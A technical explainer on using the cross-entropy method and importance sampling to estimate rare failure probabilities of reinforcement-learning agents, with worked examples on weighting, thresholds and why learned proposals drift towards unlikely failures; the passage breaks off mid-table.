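# The cross-entropy method for finding failures in reinforcement-learning agents: high failure rates, unlikely trajectories and distorted estimates

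## Rare failures and why testers sample from an altered distribution

The cross-entropy method is an algorithm that learns a probability distribution under which a rare event becomes common. It dates back to Reuven Rubinstein's 1997 work on simulating rare events. Engineers now also use it to test agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. A well-trained agent fails so seldom that ordinary test runs show few failures or none. Testers therefore run it under altered conditions that make failures common, then correct the results for the alteration. The cross-entropy method is one way to choose the alteration. The correction is exact in theory, but in practice it can give badly wrong results when the failures found are ones the agent would hardly ever meet in ordinary operation.

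### Runs, scores and failures

Researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and a transition function P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent under test is a trained policy, or a larger system that contains one, and it stays fixed during testing. One complete run produces a trajectory τ, the sequence of states, actions and disturbances.

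The tester defines failure with a score f(τ), which rises as a run gets closer to disaster, and a threshold γ. A run fails if f(τ) ≥ γ. In collision avoidance, the score is usually based on the miss distance, the smallest gap between two vehicles during the run (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020, *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*). If engineers have written the safety requirement in a formal logic, they can compute a "robustness" value, which measures how far a run stayed from breaking the requirement. Either quantity can serve as f once its sign is reversed. A graded score is more useful than a pass or fail because it also ranks the runs that did not fail, and the cross-entropy method relies on that ranking.

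The nominal distribution p(τ) describes how trajectories fall out in ordinary operation, under the agent's own policy and the disturbances that the tester assumes. The failure probability μ is the chance that a run drawn from p fails:

μ = E_p[ 1{f(τ) ≥ γ} ]

Here 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise, and E_p is the average over the nominal distribution. So μ depends on both the agent and the model of its surroundings. Testers build that model from operating data or expert judgement. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, instead used a safety specification when they tested a commercial trucking system. They added noise to the truck's perceived position of the nearest vehicle, and set the noise to the maximum that the specification allowed. The resulting failure probability is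 for a sensor at the limit of its specification. It should be lower for a real sensor, provided that less noise never makes the truck drive worse.

### What the tester can control

Randomness in a run can come from the agent or its surroundings. The agent may act at random, as a language model does when it samples its next word, and a tester can then change how often it takes each action. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), the altered distribution is a version of the model that produces the failing outputs more often. For the surroundings, the Stanford AI Lab gives sensor noise, the behaviour of other agents and the weather as typical disturbances.

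Many policies are deterministic, meaning they always choose the same action in a given state. Testers can then alter only the agent's surroundings, so they recast the problem as an adversarial Markov decision process, which *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes. The states stay the same, but the "actions" are now disturbances, each with a known nominal probability. The transition function now includes the decisions of the agent under test as well as the physics, and a measure of risk replaces the reward. In one driving example, the disturbances were a pedestrian's movements and noise in the car's sensors, and the adversary received a reward when the car hit the pedestrian. At each step, the adversary picks a disturbance, the car responds to its noisy sensor readings according to its usual policy, and the simulator computes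 the next state.

In both cases, each step samples a value x from a known distribution d(x | s), which the tester can replace with another. When the tester controls the agent's actions, x is the action and d is the policy π.

### What plain Monte Carlo costs

The obvious way to estimate μ is to run the agent N times under nominal conditions and count the share of runs that fail. This is plain Monte Carlo. Each run is a coin toss that comes up "failure" with probability μ, so its variance is μ(1 − μ), and the average of N runs has variance μ(1 − μ)/N. Taking the square root and dividing by μ gives the relative error:

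relative error = √( (1 − μ) / (μN) )

When the failure probability μ is small, estimating it with a relative error of 10% takes about 100/μ runs. In the lecture slides *Monte Carlo*, Owen (2018) works out the case of μ = 10⁻⁹, which needs about 10¹¹ runs. At a thousand runs a second, a simulator would take more than three years to finish them.

Even much larger failure probabilities are hard to measure. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained simulated humanoids to stand without falling. The median agent of the five they tested fell once in about 110,000 episodes, after training for about 300,000. Testing that agent for as many episodes as it was trained would still leave more than a 5% chance of seeing no fall. At the rate of 100/μ, estimating its failure probability to 10% would take about 11 million episodes. He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level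 Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, call this difficulty the "curse of rarity". As a policy improves, a fixed number of runs will find fewer of its remaining failures.

Observing no failures is also weak evidence of safety. Warner and colleagues ran their truck 2,000 times under nominal noise, which took 26 hours, and saw no collisions. If the failure probability μ were one in 670, 2,000 runs would still produce no collisions about one time in twenty. The result therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure probabilities above roughly 0.15%, which is not a reassuring limit for a heavy truck in a routine highway manoeuvre.

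### Importance sampling

Importance sampling gets round the shortage by drawing runs from a different distribution, the proposal q(τ), and giving each run a weight that undoes the change:

μ̂ = (1/N) · Σ w(τᵢ) · 1{f(τᵢ) ≥ γ},  with w(τ) = p(τ)/q(τ)

If the proposal makes a failure a thousand times more likely than it is in ordinary operation, that failure gets a weight of one thousandth. Runs that do not fail add nothing to the sum, whatever their weight.

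For example, a robot might have to cross a beam in two steps. At each step a gust hits it with probability 0.01, and it falls only if gusts hit on both, so the failure probability μ is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Plain Monte Carlo would need about a million crossings to estimate μ with a 10% error. If the tester raises the probability of a gust to 0.5 at each step, a quarter of the crossings end in a fall. Each fall has weight (0.01/0.5)² = 0.0004, so the expected estimate is 0.25 × 0.0004 = 0.0001, which equals μ. This method needs only about 300 crossings for the same 10% error.

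The estimate is right on average because averaging w(τ)·1{f(τ) ≥ γ} over q means summing (p/q) × q over the failing trajectories. The q cancels, leaving the total nominal probability of failure, μ. This requires q to be above zero for every failing trajectory that p can produce. If the robot could also slip on a wet beam, but the proposal never included a wet beam, the estimate would leave out every such fall and no one could detect the omission from the data.

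Most proposals in use, such as bell curves that never quite reach zero, meet this condition automatically. But a proposal may allow some kind of failure and still produce it so rarely that no batch of practical size contains one. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate* acknowledges this limitation for its own importance-sampling estimate. An estimate can therefore be right on average over endless repetitions and still be wrong in nearly every one.

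How far the estimate scatters, its variance, depends on the choice of q. When Llorente and Martino (2025), in *Optimality in importance sampling*, call a proposal optimal they mean chiefly that it makes this variance as small as possible, and they point out that a proposal close to the optimum can do better than sampling from p itself. For a failure probability the optimum is

q*(τ) = 1{f(τ) ≥ γ} · p(τ) / μ

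This is the failure distribution, which is the nominal distribution with the safe trajectories removed and the rest rescaled to total 1. It produces only failures, in the same relative proportions as in ordinary operation. Every draw from it has a weight of exactly μ, so a single run would be enough to find μ. For the robot on the beam, under q* a gust hits at both steps in every run, and each fall has a weight of 0.0001. Owen calls the ideal proposal perfect but unattainable, since writing it down requires already knowing μ. It can still serve as a target, and the cross-entropy method moves q towards it in stages.

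The formula for q* assumes that the tester controls all the randomness in a run. Uesato and colleagues controlled only the humanoid's starting pose, so the remaining randomness meant that a given pose x led to a fall with some probability f*(x) between 0 and 1. They show that the best proposal samples poses in proportion to √f*(x) · p(x). If the pose fully determined the outcome, f* would be 0 or 1 everywhere, so √f* would equal f* and the formula would reduce to the failure distribution. Altering the distribution of the controlled part helps less when that part has less influence on the outcome. Corso and colleagues make the corresponding point about runs of many steps, where the variance of the estimate increases when the altered choices have less influence on the next state.

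### Why the transition probabilities cancel

The weight p(τ)/q(τ) looks impossible to compute for a realistic simulator. The probability of a whole trajectory includes the probability of every transition along the way, and a simulator will produce a next state without reporting how likely it was. Written out for a run of T steps, the two distributions are

p(τ) = P(s₀) · ∏ d(xₜ | sₜ₋₁) · P(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, xₜ)

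q(τ) = P(s₀) · ∏ q(xₜ | sₜ₋₁) · P(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, xₜ)

where ∏ multiplies the terms for t = 1 to T. The tester changed only how x is drawn. The starting state and the transitions have the same probabilities in both lines, so they drop out of the ratio:

w(τ) = ∏ d(xₜ | sₜ₋₁) / q(xₜ | sₜ₋₁)

Corso and colleagues derive this for a tester who alters actions. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, derive it for disturbances, where the sensor model and the agent's own policy cancel too. The tester can therefore treat the agent and simulator as a black box, and needs to know only the nominal and altered probabilities of the values drawn. This holds only if everything else in the run works as it did before, as He and colleagues point out. For example, a tester who also slowed down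 the traffic, and left that change out of the weights, would estimate the failure probability for the slower traffic instead of the original traffic.

In the same formula, mild alterations at each step can compound into an extreme ratio over a long run. A ratio of 0.9 at every step multiplies out to about 0.00003 over 100 steps.

### Any failure, the likeliest failure, or how often

Testers look for failures for different reasons, and a technique that suits one purpose may do poorly at another. The survey by Corso and colleagues separates three tasks. Falsification means finding any disturbance sequence that makes the agent fail. Most-likely failure analysis means finding the failure-causing sequence with the highest nominal probability. Failure probability estimation means computing μ.

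The first task may be enough for an engineer hunting for bugs, who needs only one failure and hardly cares how probable it is. The second avoids spending effort on freak accidents. A common technique for the second task, *adaptive stress testing*, trains another reinforcement-learning agent to choose the disturbances. *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation* (2020) gives a simple form of this agent's reward, which adds a bonus for reaching a failure to a multiple of the log-probability of each disturbance, so that improbable disturbances lower the reward. Only the third task bears on whether to deploy the agent under test, and it requires all the kinds of failure in their right proportions.

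The last two tasks both involve the failure distribution q*. The likeliest failure is its highest point, as *HOLMES* (2026), a paper on yield estimation, points out. Estimating μ well requires samples from the whole of q*, because the peak may hold only a small part of its total probability.

In the humanoid experiments, Uesato and colleagues used data from earlier versions of each agent, which fell more often, to train a predictor of which starting poses lead to falls. With this predictor, they found a fall after a median of 33 episodes. Estimating the failure probability to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, took 15,000 episodes with the same kind of predictor and 510,000 with plain Monte Carlo.

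Warner and colleagues compared adaptive stress testing with diffusion-based failure sampling on the truck. The diffusion method repeatedly trains a generative model on the most dangerous noise sequences so far, with the aim of sampling from the whole failure distribution. In 300 evaluation runs each, stress testing produced collisions about 95% of the time and diffusion sampling about 3%. But the diffusion sampler's collisions were far more probable, with an average log-probability of about −1,491, against −2,870 for stress testing. (These log-probabilities are summed only up to the moment of impact, so they depend somewhat on how early the collision came.) Adaptive stress testing is meant to look for the most likely failure, but after a training run that the simulation environment kept short, it had settled on a pattern of failures much less likely than the most likely ones available.

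### Failure rate and failure probability

The 95% and 3% figures are values of the failure rate r, the share of runs drawn from the proposal that fail. This rate measures how efficiently the tester produces failures. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) defines it this way and treats a high value as a sign that little computation went to harmless runs. The failure rate does not directly measure the agent's safety, since a tester can raise r just by making the disturbances more violent.

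The literature uses "failure rate" for more than one quantity. Uesato and colleagues use it for what this report calls the failure probability μ. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) uses it both for its failure sampler, where a high value is good, and for its driving planner, where a low value is good. Warner and colleagues list the 0% from plain Monte Carlo in the same column as the 95% and the 3%, although the 0% estimates μ and the other two figures are values of r.

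The exact relation between the two follows from the importance-sampling formula:

μ = r × (average weight of the failing runs)

For the robot on the beam, μ is 0.25 × 0.0004. The agent and its surroundings determine μ, so any proposal that raises r must lower the average weight of its failures in proportion. An estimate of μ is therefore only as good as the tester's estimate of that average, and even a batch made up almost entirely of failures can give a poor estimate.

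## How the cross-entropy method learns to produce failures

Testers cannot write down the ideal proposal q*, so they use the cross-entropy method to search for the closest match to it within a family of distributions that are easy to sample from, such as bell curves. Each member of the family, q_θ, is determined by its parameters θ, so testers choose a proposal by choosing θ. For a bell curve, these parameters are the mean and the spread.

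### From the ideal proposal to a weighted fit

The method measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q* to q_θ:

D(q* ‖ q_θ) = E_q*[ ln q*(τ) − ln q_θ(τ) ]

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they become more different. Its value depends on their order. Here the average is taken over true failures, so the divergence is very large if q_θ almost never produces some kind of failure that really occurs, which is the omission that importance sampling handles worst.

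The term ln q*(τ) does not involve θ, so its average is a constant and drops out of the minimisation. What remains, −E_q*[ln q_θ(τ)], is the cross-entropy of the two distributions. Making it small means making E_q*[ln q_θ(τ)] large. That average still runs over q*, but q* is just 1{f(τ) ≥ γ} · p(τ) / μ. Substituting this gives an average over the nominal distribution, divided by μ. Dividing by μ scales the result equally for every θ, so it drops out too:

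θ* = argmax_θ E_p[ 1{f(τ) ≥ γ} · ln q_θ(τ) ]

Here argmax_θ means the θ that makes the expression largest. The expression no longer contains the failure probability μ, so a tester can look for the best proposal without knowing it.

Runs drawn from p hardly ever fail, so the method applies importance sampling a second time. It draws the runs from the proposal currently in use, q_k, and corrects each one by its weight:

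θ_k+1 = argmax_θ (1/N) · Σ w(τᵢ) · 1{f(τᵢ) ≥ γ} · ln q_θ(τᵢ),  with w(τ) = p(τ)/q_k(τ)

This is a weighted maximum-likelihood fit, which picks the parameters that make the observed data most probable. The indicator restricts the fit to the failing runs, and each run counts in proportion to its weight. For a trajectory, ln q_θ(τ) is a sum over steps. The transition probabilities in that sum do not depend on θ, so Corso and colleagues drop them in their paper on rare-event estimation. The tester only has to fit the distribution of the values drawn at each step.

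Rubinstein's 1997 algorithm chose the parameters that minimised the variance of the estimate, not the cross-entropy. Minimising variance is closer to what a tester wants, but the variance involves squared weights, and *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*, by Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn, describes minimising it as difficult in general. Rubinstein switched to cross-entropy in papers of 1999 and 2001, which gives an explicit formula for the best θ in many common families of distributions. *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method*, by de Boer, Kroese and colleagues (2005), says the same papers showed that the procedure could also solve hard optimisation problems. This use led to a slightly different algorithm, which testers of agents have also adopted.

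### One round, and why the threshold moves

If the first batch contains no failures, every indicator in the formula is zero and all values of θ do equally well. The method gets round this by starting with an easier target. It treats the runs that came closest to failure as if they had failed, fits the proposal to them, and raises the standard in the next round. One round goes as follows:

1. Draw N runs from the current proposal q_k. In the first round this is the nominal distribution.
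2. Compute the score f of each run and sort the runs by it.
3. Set the threshold γ_k at the score that the top fraction ρ of the runs reach. If that score is above γ, use γ.
4. Take every run that reaches γ_k as an elite sample and compute its weight p/q_k.
5. Fit θ to the elite samples, counting each by its weight. This gives q_k+1.
6. If γ_k is still below γ, go back to step 1. Otherwise draw a final batch from the new proposal and estimate μ from it.

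Kroese and colleagues suggest perhaps 1,000 runs for each learning round and 100,000 for the final batch. Corso and colleagues skip the separate final batch and estimate μ from the runs of all rounds, each with its own weight.

The limit in step 3 keeps the method from favoring increasingly severe failures. Once more than a fraction ρ of the batch fails, every failing run is an elite sample, whether the crash is violent or slight. The rule is γ_k = min(γ, the score at the top fraction ρ). Corso and colleagues print "max" in their text but "min" in their pseudo-code, and "min" is correct when high scores mean failure. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) correctly uses "max" because its method looks for runs with low returns.

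De Boer and colleagues illustrate the procedure on a network of five links with random lengths. They estimate the probability that the shortest route across it is longer than 2, which is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. With 1,000 samples per round and ρ = 0.1, the threshold rose from 0.575 to 1.032, 1.502, 1.917 and finally 2. Over these rounds, the average length of the first link rose from 0.25 to 1.69, while that of the third rose only from 0.10 to 0.13, which suggests that long routes depended very little on the third link. A final batch of 100,000 samples estimated the probability with a relative error of about 3%, and the computation took three seconds. Plain Monte Carlo needed 100 million samples and nearly two hours for the same accuracy.

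The number of rounds is roughly predictable. If every fit were perfect, each round would multiply the target's probability under the nominal distribution by ρ. With ρ = 0.1, reaching 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ should take five rounds, as it did here. A smaller ρ means fewer rounds but also fewer elite samples to fit (only ten when N = 1,000 and ρ = 0.01), so each fit is noisier. De Boer and colleagues give 0.01 to 0.1 as the typical range, and *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), which applies the method to self-driving software, uses 0.01 to 0.2.

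This procedure doesn't work with a yes-or-no outcome when failures are rare. Suppose the score is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and fewer than a fraction ρ of the runs fail. The threshold is then 0, which every run reaches, so the whole batch is elite. Fitting the proposal to the whole batch with its weights gives back the nominal distribution, apart from sampling noise. The proposal therefore stays where it started until a batch happens to contain enough failures.

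A graded score also has to rank near misses sensibly. In their survey of safety validation, Corso and colleagues use the example of a rule that two aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at once. The usual robustness value at each moment is the larger of two margins, the horizontal gap minus 500 and the vertical gap minus 100. Aircraft 3,000 feet apart horizontally therefore get 2,500, whether their altitudes differ by 50 feet or by 1,000. Bringing the altitudes together doesn't improve a run's rank until the horizontal gap is small too. Corso and colleagues warn that variables with large values can dominate a robustness score in this way. Rescaling the variables helps, but the tester has to know their ranges.

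### The Gaussian update, worked by hand

For a bell curve, or Gaussian, with mean m and standard deviation σ,

ln q_θ(x) = −ln σ − (x − m)² / (2σ²) + constant

Putting this into the weighted sum and setting the derivatives to zero gives the new parameters directly, with all sums over the elite samples:

m = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ

σ² = Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − m)² / Σ wᵢ

The new mean and variance are thus the weighted mean and variance of the elite samples. If x is a list of numbers, the squared difference becomes a matrix of products, (xᵢ − m)(xᵢ − m)ᵀ, and its weighted average is the new covariance matrix. Only the relative sizes of the weights matter.

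Suppose a robot receives one push per run. In ordinary operation, the strength x of the push follows a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the score is x. After a few rounds, the proposal has mean 2 and standard deviation 1. The tester draws 40 runs with ρ = 0.1, and the four strongest pushes are 3, 3.5, 4 and 4.5. The weight p(x)/q(x) for these two distributions is e^(2 − 2x).

| Push x | Weight | Share of the weighted fit | Share of an equal fit |
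|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.0183 | 64% | 25% |
| 3.5 | 0.0067 | 24% | 25% |
| 4.0 | 0.0025 | 9% | 25% |
| 4.5 | 0.0009 | 3% | 25% |

The weighted fit has mean 3.25 and standard deviation 0.39. If the four runs count equally, the mean is 3.75 and the standard deviation 0.56. The weighted fit is much closer here to this round's target, the nominal distribution restricted to pushes of 3 or more, which has an exact mean of 3.28. The equal fit's mean is too high because the proposal, centred on 2, produces strong pushes far too often, and equal weights don't correct for this.

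The drawback of the weighted fit is that it depends mostly on one run. If the weakest elite push had been 3.2 instead of 3, the new mean would have moved with it. When the weights in a batch are very uneven, the fit is unstable however many runs the batch contains.

The choice of family limits how good even the best fit can be. Suppose the robot falls if a push in either direction is stronger than 3. The closest single Gaussian to q* then has mean 0, where the robot is safe, and a standard deviation of about 3.3. Only 36% of its pushes would topple the robot. Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues (2023) mention the same restriction in *Train Hard, Fight Easy* for any family of single-peaked distributions, each of which can concentrate samples around only one region. A mixture of several Gaussians is more flexible, but fitting one takes an iterative procedure instead of the two formulas above.

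### The estimation version and the optimisation version

The algorithm described so far is the estimation version, which keeps the weights. The optimisation version drops them and fits the proposal to all the elite samples equally. It arose because optimising a function resembles estimating a rare event. *CEoptim* (2015), which describes a software package for the method, explains the connection for a minimum. If the threshold is close to the function's lowest value, hardly any random inputs reach it. The ideal proposal for that rare event concentrates around the input that gives the lowest value, so learning the proposal is a way to find that input.

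De Boer and colleagues give a small example in which the task is to guess a hidden string of ten digits, each 0 or 1, knowing only how many digits of each guess are right. The proposal starts by giving every position a probability of one half of being 1. In each round, the program draws 50 strings from the proposal, keeps roughly the best tenth, and sets each position's probability to the share of those strings that have a 1 there. After three rounds, every probability is exactly 0 or 1, and the proposal produces only the correct string.

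In this problem the starting probabilities of one half are arbitrary and don't reflect how often any string occurs, so de Boer and colleagues leave out the weights that would correct for them. In testing, however, the starting distribution is the nominal one, which defines μ. Without the weights, each round fits the proposal to the elite part of the *current* proposal, and the nominal distribution has no influence after the first round. Over many rounds, the proposal can drift towards disturbances that the agent would hardly ever meet.

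Published pseudo-code differs on exactly this point, and often under the same name:

| Pseudo-code | Purpose | Fit to the elite samples | Limit on the threshold | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Boer and colleagues, estimation | Estimate μ | By weight | γ | When the threshold reaches γ |
| Kroese and colleagues | Estimate μ | By weight | γ | When the threshold reaches γ |
| Greenberg and colleagues, *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* | Train an agent on hard conditions | By weight | Worst share α of ordinary returns | At the end of training |
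| Greenberg and colleagues, *Train Hard, Fight Easy* | Train an agent on hard tasks | By weight | Worst share α of ordinary returns | At the end of training |
| De Boer and colleagues, optimisation | Find the best input | Equally | None | When the threshold or the proposal settles |

Two more recent descriptions belong with the last row. Moss (2021), in *Algorithms for Efficient Validation of Black-Box Systems*, starts from the problem of estimating a rare-event probability and derives the same average over the nominal distribution as above. But the pseudo-code takes a fixed number of top runs, fits a Gaussian to their unweighted mean and covariance, and stops after a set number of rounds. This agrees with the derivation only in a first round that starts from the nominal distribution, when every weight is 1. The missing weights may not matter for Moss's purpose, which was to find failures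 with few simulator calls, but they would matter to a reader who used the same code to choose a proposal for estimating μ.

De Vries, Lawrence and Dai (2026) print nearly the same loop in *Follow the Winners*, again with equal counting and a fixed number of rounds. They label it as the method for optimisation and adapt it to improve language-model agents by training them on their better runs. Neither version has a limit at γ. If either continues after the top runs have all become failures, it favours the most extreme of these failures.

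Some implementations fall between the two versions. In their 2022 experiments, Greenberg and colleagues kept the weights but clipped them to between 1/5 and 5 for numerical stability. All four weights in the push example are below 1/5, so this rule would raise them all to 1/5 and make the weighted fit the same as the equal-weight fit. A tester who reads only that an implementation "uses importance weights" could miss the effect of clipping.

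### What the proposal ranges over

The formulas above hold for any random quantity x that the tester controls. In a sequential problem, x can be a few settings fixed at the start of the run, the full list of disturbances, or the disturbance at a single step.

The simplest option is to adjust only a handful of scenario parameters. In one maze experiment by Greenberg and colleagues, a guard is on duty in 20% of runs, and the agent loses 32 points on average for passing. The method adjusts only those two numbers, using the weighted averages of the elite runs. In *Train Hard, Fight Easy* it adjusts a single number, the average intensity of the rain that makes a bridge slippery. With so few parameters, the proposal is easy to fit from a small batch, and each weight is a ratio of one or two probabilities instead of a long product. But the proposal can't adjust anything that happens after the run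 begins.

When the chosen parameters stop mattering, the proposal can go back to the original distribution, as it gradually did in the maze. The method sampled expensive guards early in training, but once the agent had learned to take the long way round, the guard no longer affected its return. Elite runs were then unrelated to the guard, so after weighting they had much the same mix of guards as ordinary runs, and fitting to them pulled the proposal back. Greenberg and colleagues also drew a fifth of every batch from the original distribution, which would have pulled the proposal back even if the fit had weighted all elite runs equally. Without those runs, an equally weighted fit would have had no tendency to go back.

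The second choice is the whole disturbance sequence, x = (x₁, …, x_T), as in the survey by Corso and colleagues. The proposal can then place a push when it does the most harm, but the number of parameters grows quickly with the length of the run. For a pendulum pushed randomly once at each of 20 steps, a full Gaussian has 20 means and 210 variances and covariances. At 100 steps, it has 5,050 variances and covariances. If the tester fits these to 100 elite sequences, the proposal covers only a flat slice of the space of sequences. It therefore gives zero probability to almost every failure, which breaks the basic condition for importance sampling.

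Treating the steps as independent avoids that problem, because the Gaussian then needs only a mean and a variance for each step. But such a Gaussian cannot represent a pattern such as two pushes that are dangerous only when they act in the same direction. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing* works in too many dimensions to use the explicit formulas, so it solves a convex optimisation problem in every round instead.

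Long sequences make a good proposal hard to learn even when the family fits well. Kroese and colleagues tested the method on 80 independent yes-or-no variables, each with a probability of 0.1 of being "yes", and estimated the chance that at least 48 of them would be "yes". The best proposal of this form sets every probability to 0.6. After five rounds of 10,000 samples, the learned probabilities were scattered widely around that value, and a typical final estimate was 3 × 10⁻²⁸, compared with the true answer of 8.1 × 10⁻²⁸. They then drew samples from q* itself by Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves from one failure to another in small random changes and does not require knowing μ. Those samples are already in the right proportions, so the fit can weight them equally. This gave an estimate of 7.96 × 10⁻²⁸ with a fifth as many samples for learning. However, the technique requires an explicit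 score function, which most simulators of trained agents do not provide. Kroese and colleagues add that larger batches would also have improved the original method considerably, but would have required more simulation.

The third choice is a single distribution that the proposal reuses at every step, whatever the state. In a driving game from the 2022 paper by Greenberg and colleagues, the agent follows another car whose driver picks one of five actions 20 times per run. Hard braking has a probability of only 0.002 each time, so about 4% of ordinary runs contain any. The proposal consists of five probabilities. To update them, the method counts how often each action occurs in the elite runs, with every action carrying the weight of its whole run:

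new probability of action a = Σ wᵢ · nᵢ(a) / (20 · Σ wᵢ)

where nᵢ(a) is the number of times that action a occurs in run i. The number of parameters is the same however long the run is, and each elite run supplies 20 observations. The weakness is that the proposal cannot choose its moment. To get one hard brake per run on average, it has to raise the probability to 0.05 at all 20 steps, including those where the agent is too far behind for braking to matter.

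Corso and colleagues used this third form as their cross-entropy baseline on the pendulum. It draws pushes from the same distribution whether the pendulum is upright or already falling. Their own algorithms keep the weighted fit but use a neural network to make the distribution depend on the state, and they fit the network by gradient descent instead of an explicit formula.

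## Why the failures it finds tend to be unlikely

Every failure of a well-trained agent is rare, so rarity alone is no reason to dismiss one. A failure counts as unlikely here if its probability under the nominal distribution p is far below that of typical failures in ordinary operation, which are draws from the failure distribution q*. The cross-entropy method tends to produce such unlikely failures for five reasons, and larger batches are a practical fix for only one of them.

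### Comparing a failure with true failures

Suppose a robot takes 25 steps and receives a sideways push at each one. The pushes are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and positive values are pushes to the right. The robot falls if the pushes add up to 20 or more. Their sum has a standard deviation of √25 = 5, so a fall requires a sum at least four standard deviations above the mean. The failure probability μ is about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, or one run in 32,000.

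The log-density of a run is

ln p(τ) = −½ Σ xₜ² − 23.0

Differences between natural logarithms are measured in nats. One nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.7, and 30 nats correspond to a factor of about 10¹³.

| Kind of run | Average ln p |
|---|---|
| 25 pushes of exactly 0 | −23.0 |
| The likeliest fall: 25 pushes of exactly 0.8 | −31.0 |
| Ordinary runs | −35.5 |
| True falls, drawn from q* | −43.9 |
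| Falls after five unweighted rounds | −74.0 |

The most likely fall has a higher probability density than an average ordinary run, even though ordinary runs almost always end safely. Density is probability per unit of volume, and sequences close to 25 equal pushes fill a far smaller volume than sequences of scattered pushes. A tester who compared the log-likelihood of a failure with that of ordinary runs could therefore wrongly conclude that falling is more common than walking.

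The most likely fall is no better as a reference point. Its log-density is 13 nats above the average for true falls, so nearly all true falls would look improbable beside it. The right reference point is the average over q*, and differences from it should be judged against the standard deviation of the log-densities of true falls, which is about 3.6 nats. The falls in the last row are 30 nats below the average, or more than eight standard deviations.

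Published comparisons don't always use this reference point. Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, tested software that predicts an aircraft's path from a list of waypoints. In 5,000 runs each, plain Monte Carlo found 5 failures and the cross-entropy method found 24. The paper describes those 24 as having very low relative likelihood, but the size of the difference is hard to interpret. It defines relative likelihood as one mean log-likelihood divided by another and reads values above 1 as more likely, but when both logarithms are negative, a larger ratio means less likely. The reference group was also only the five Monte Carlo failures. Moss and colleagues set the proposal by hand to place waypoints about 1 nautical mile apart, compared with a nominal average of 50, so some of the low likelihood may come from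 that choice and not from the refitting.

### Refits that reward only severity

Without the weights, the nominal distribution has no influence after the first round. Nothing then favours likely failures over unlikely ones, so the proposal can drift towards unlikely ones.

The top tenth of a Gaussian averages 1.755 standard deviations above its mean. For the robot, each unweighted round with ρ = 0.1 therefore raises the average sum of the pushes by 5 × 1.755 ≈ 8.8, and the average push by 0.35. After five rounds, the average push is about 1.75 and the average sum is about 44, whereas a true fall has an average sum of only 21.

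In the estimation version, the weights and the limit that stops the threshold from rising above γ both oppose this drift. The table shows the results with and without each, in all four combinations, after five rounds with ρ = 0.1. The batches are so large that chance does not affect the results, and the variance of each push is fixed at 1. (Fitting the variances as well would hardly change the weighted result with a limit, because each would fall only to about 0.96.) The gap is how much less likely, in nats, the falls produced are on average than true falls.

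| Fit to the elite samples | Limit at γ | Mean push | Failure rate r | Gap in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By weight | Yes | 0.85 | 0.59 | 3 |
| Equally | Yes | 1.07 | 0.91 | 7 |
| By weight | No | 1.53 | 0.9999 | 21 |
| Equally | No | 1.75 | above 0.99999 | 30 |

In this example, the missing limit does more harm than the missing weights. Without the limit, a weighted fit still matches the nominal distribution above the current threshold, but that threshold is about 38 by the fifth round. The proposal is then good for estimating the probability of an event far rarer than a fall.

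The stopping rule matters for the same reason. If the tester counts the elite runs equally but stops as soon as the threshold reaches γ, the method ends after three rounds, with a mean push of 0.93, a failure rate of 0.74 and a gap of about 4 nats. Most of the damage comes from refitting after the proposal already produces plenty of failures, as an implementation with a fixed number of rounds may do.

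Even the best row has a gap of 3 nats because a Gaussian has the wrong shape. Under q*, most falls have a sum just above 20, and more violent ones quickly become rare. The fitted Gaussian is symmetric around a sum of 21, so its falls have an average sum of about 24. The 3-nat gap is still within the ordinary variation among true falls.

Larger batches can't stop the drift, since the table already shows what happens with batches of unlimited size. Smaller updates only slow it down. De Boer and colleagues recommend moving the parameters only part of the way to each new fit, and found that 40% to 90% of the way works best. At 50%, the unweighted method would take ten rounds instead of five to reach a mean push of 1.75.

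A tester can also include likelihood in the score, as adaptive stress testing does. In the flight-path experiment, that method found failures in 88% of its runs, and their reported likelihood was higher than that of the failures found by the cross-entropy method. But a search that maximises likelihood among failures moves towards the single most likely one. For the robot, that is 25 pushes of exactly 0.8, which is 13 nats more likely than an average true fall but just as unrepresentative.

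### Pushes at the wrong moments

In the example so far, every push counts equally, so it makes sense to strengthen all of them. But many agents are vulnerable only at particular moments. Suppose the robot falls only if the push at one critical step is 4 or more, perhaps because it is standing on one leg at that moment. The critical step comes at a random time, but an observer could recognise it from the robot's state. The failure probability μ is again 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. A true fall now consists of one very strong push and 24 ordinary ones.

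A proposal that reacts to the state can leave the 24 other pushes alone. A proposal that draws every push from the same distribution can't, and the results are very different:

| Proposal | Failure rate r | Gap in nats |
|---|---|---|
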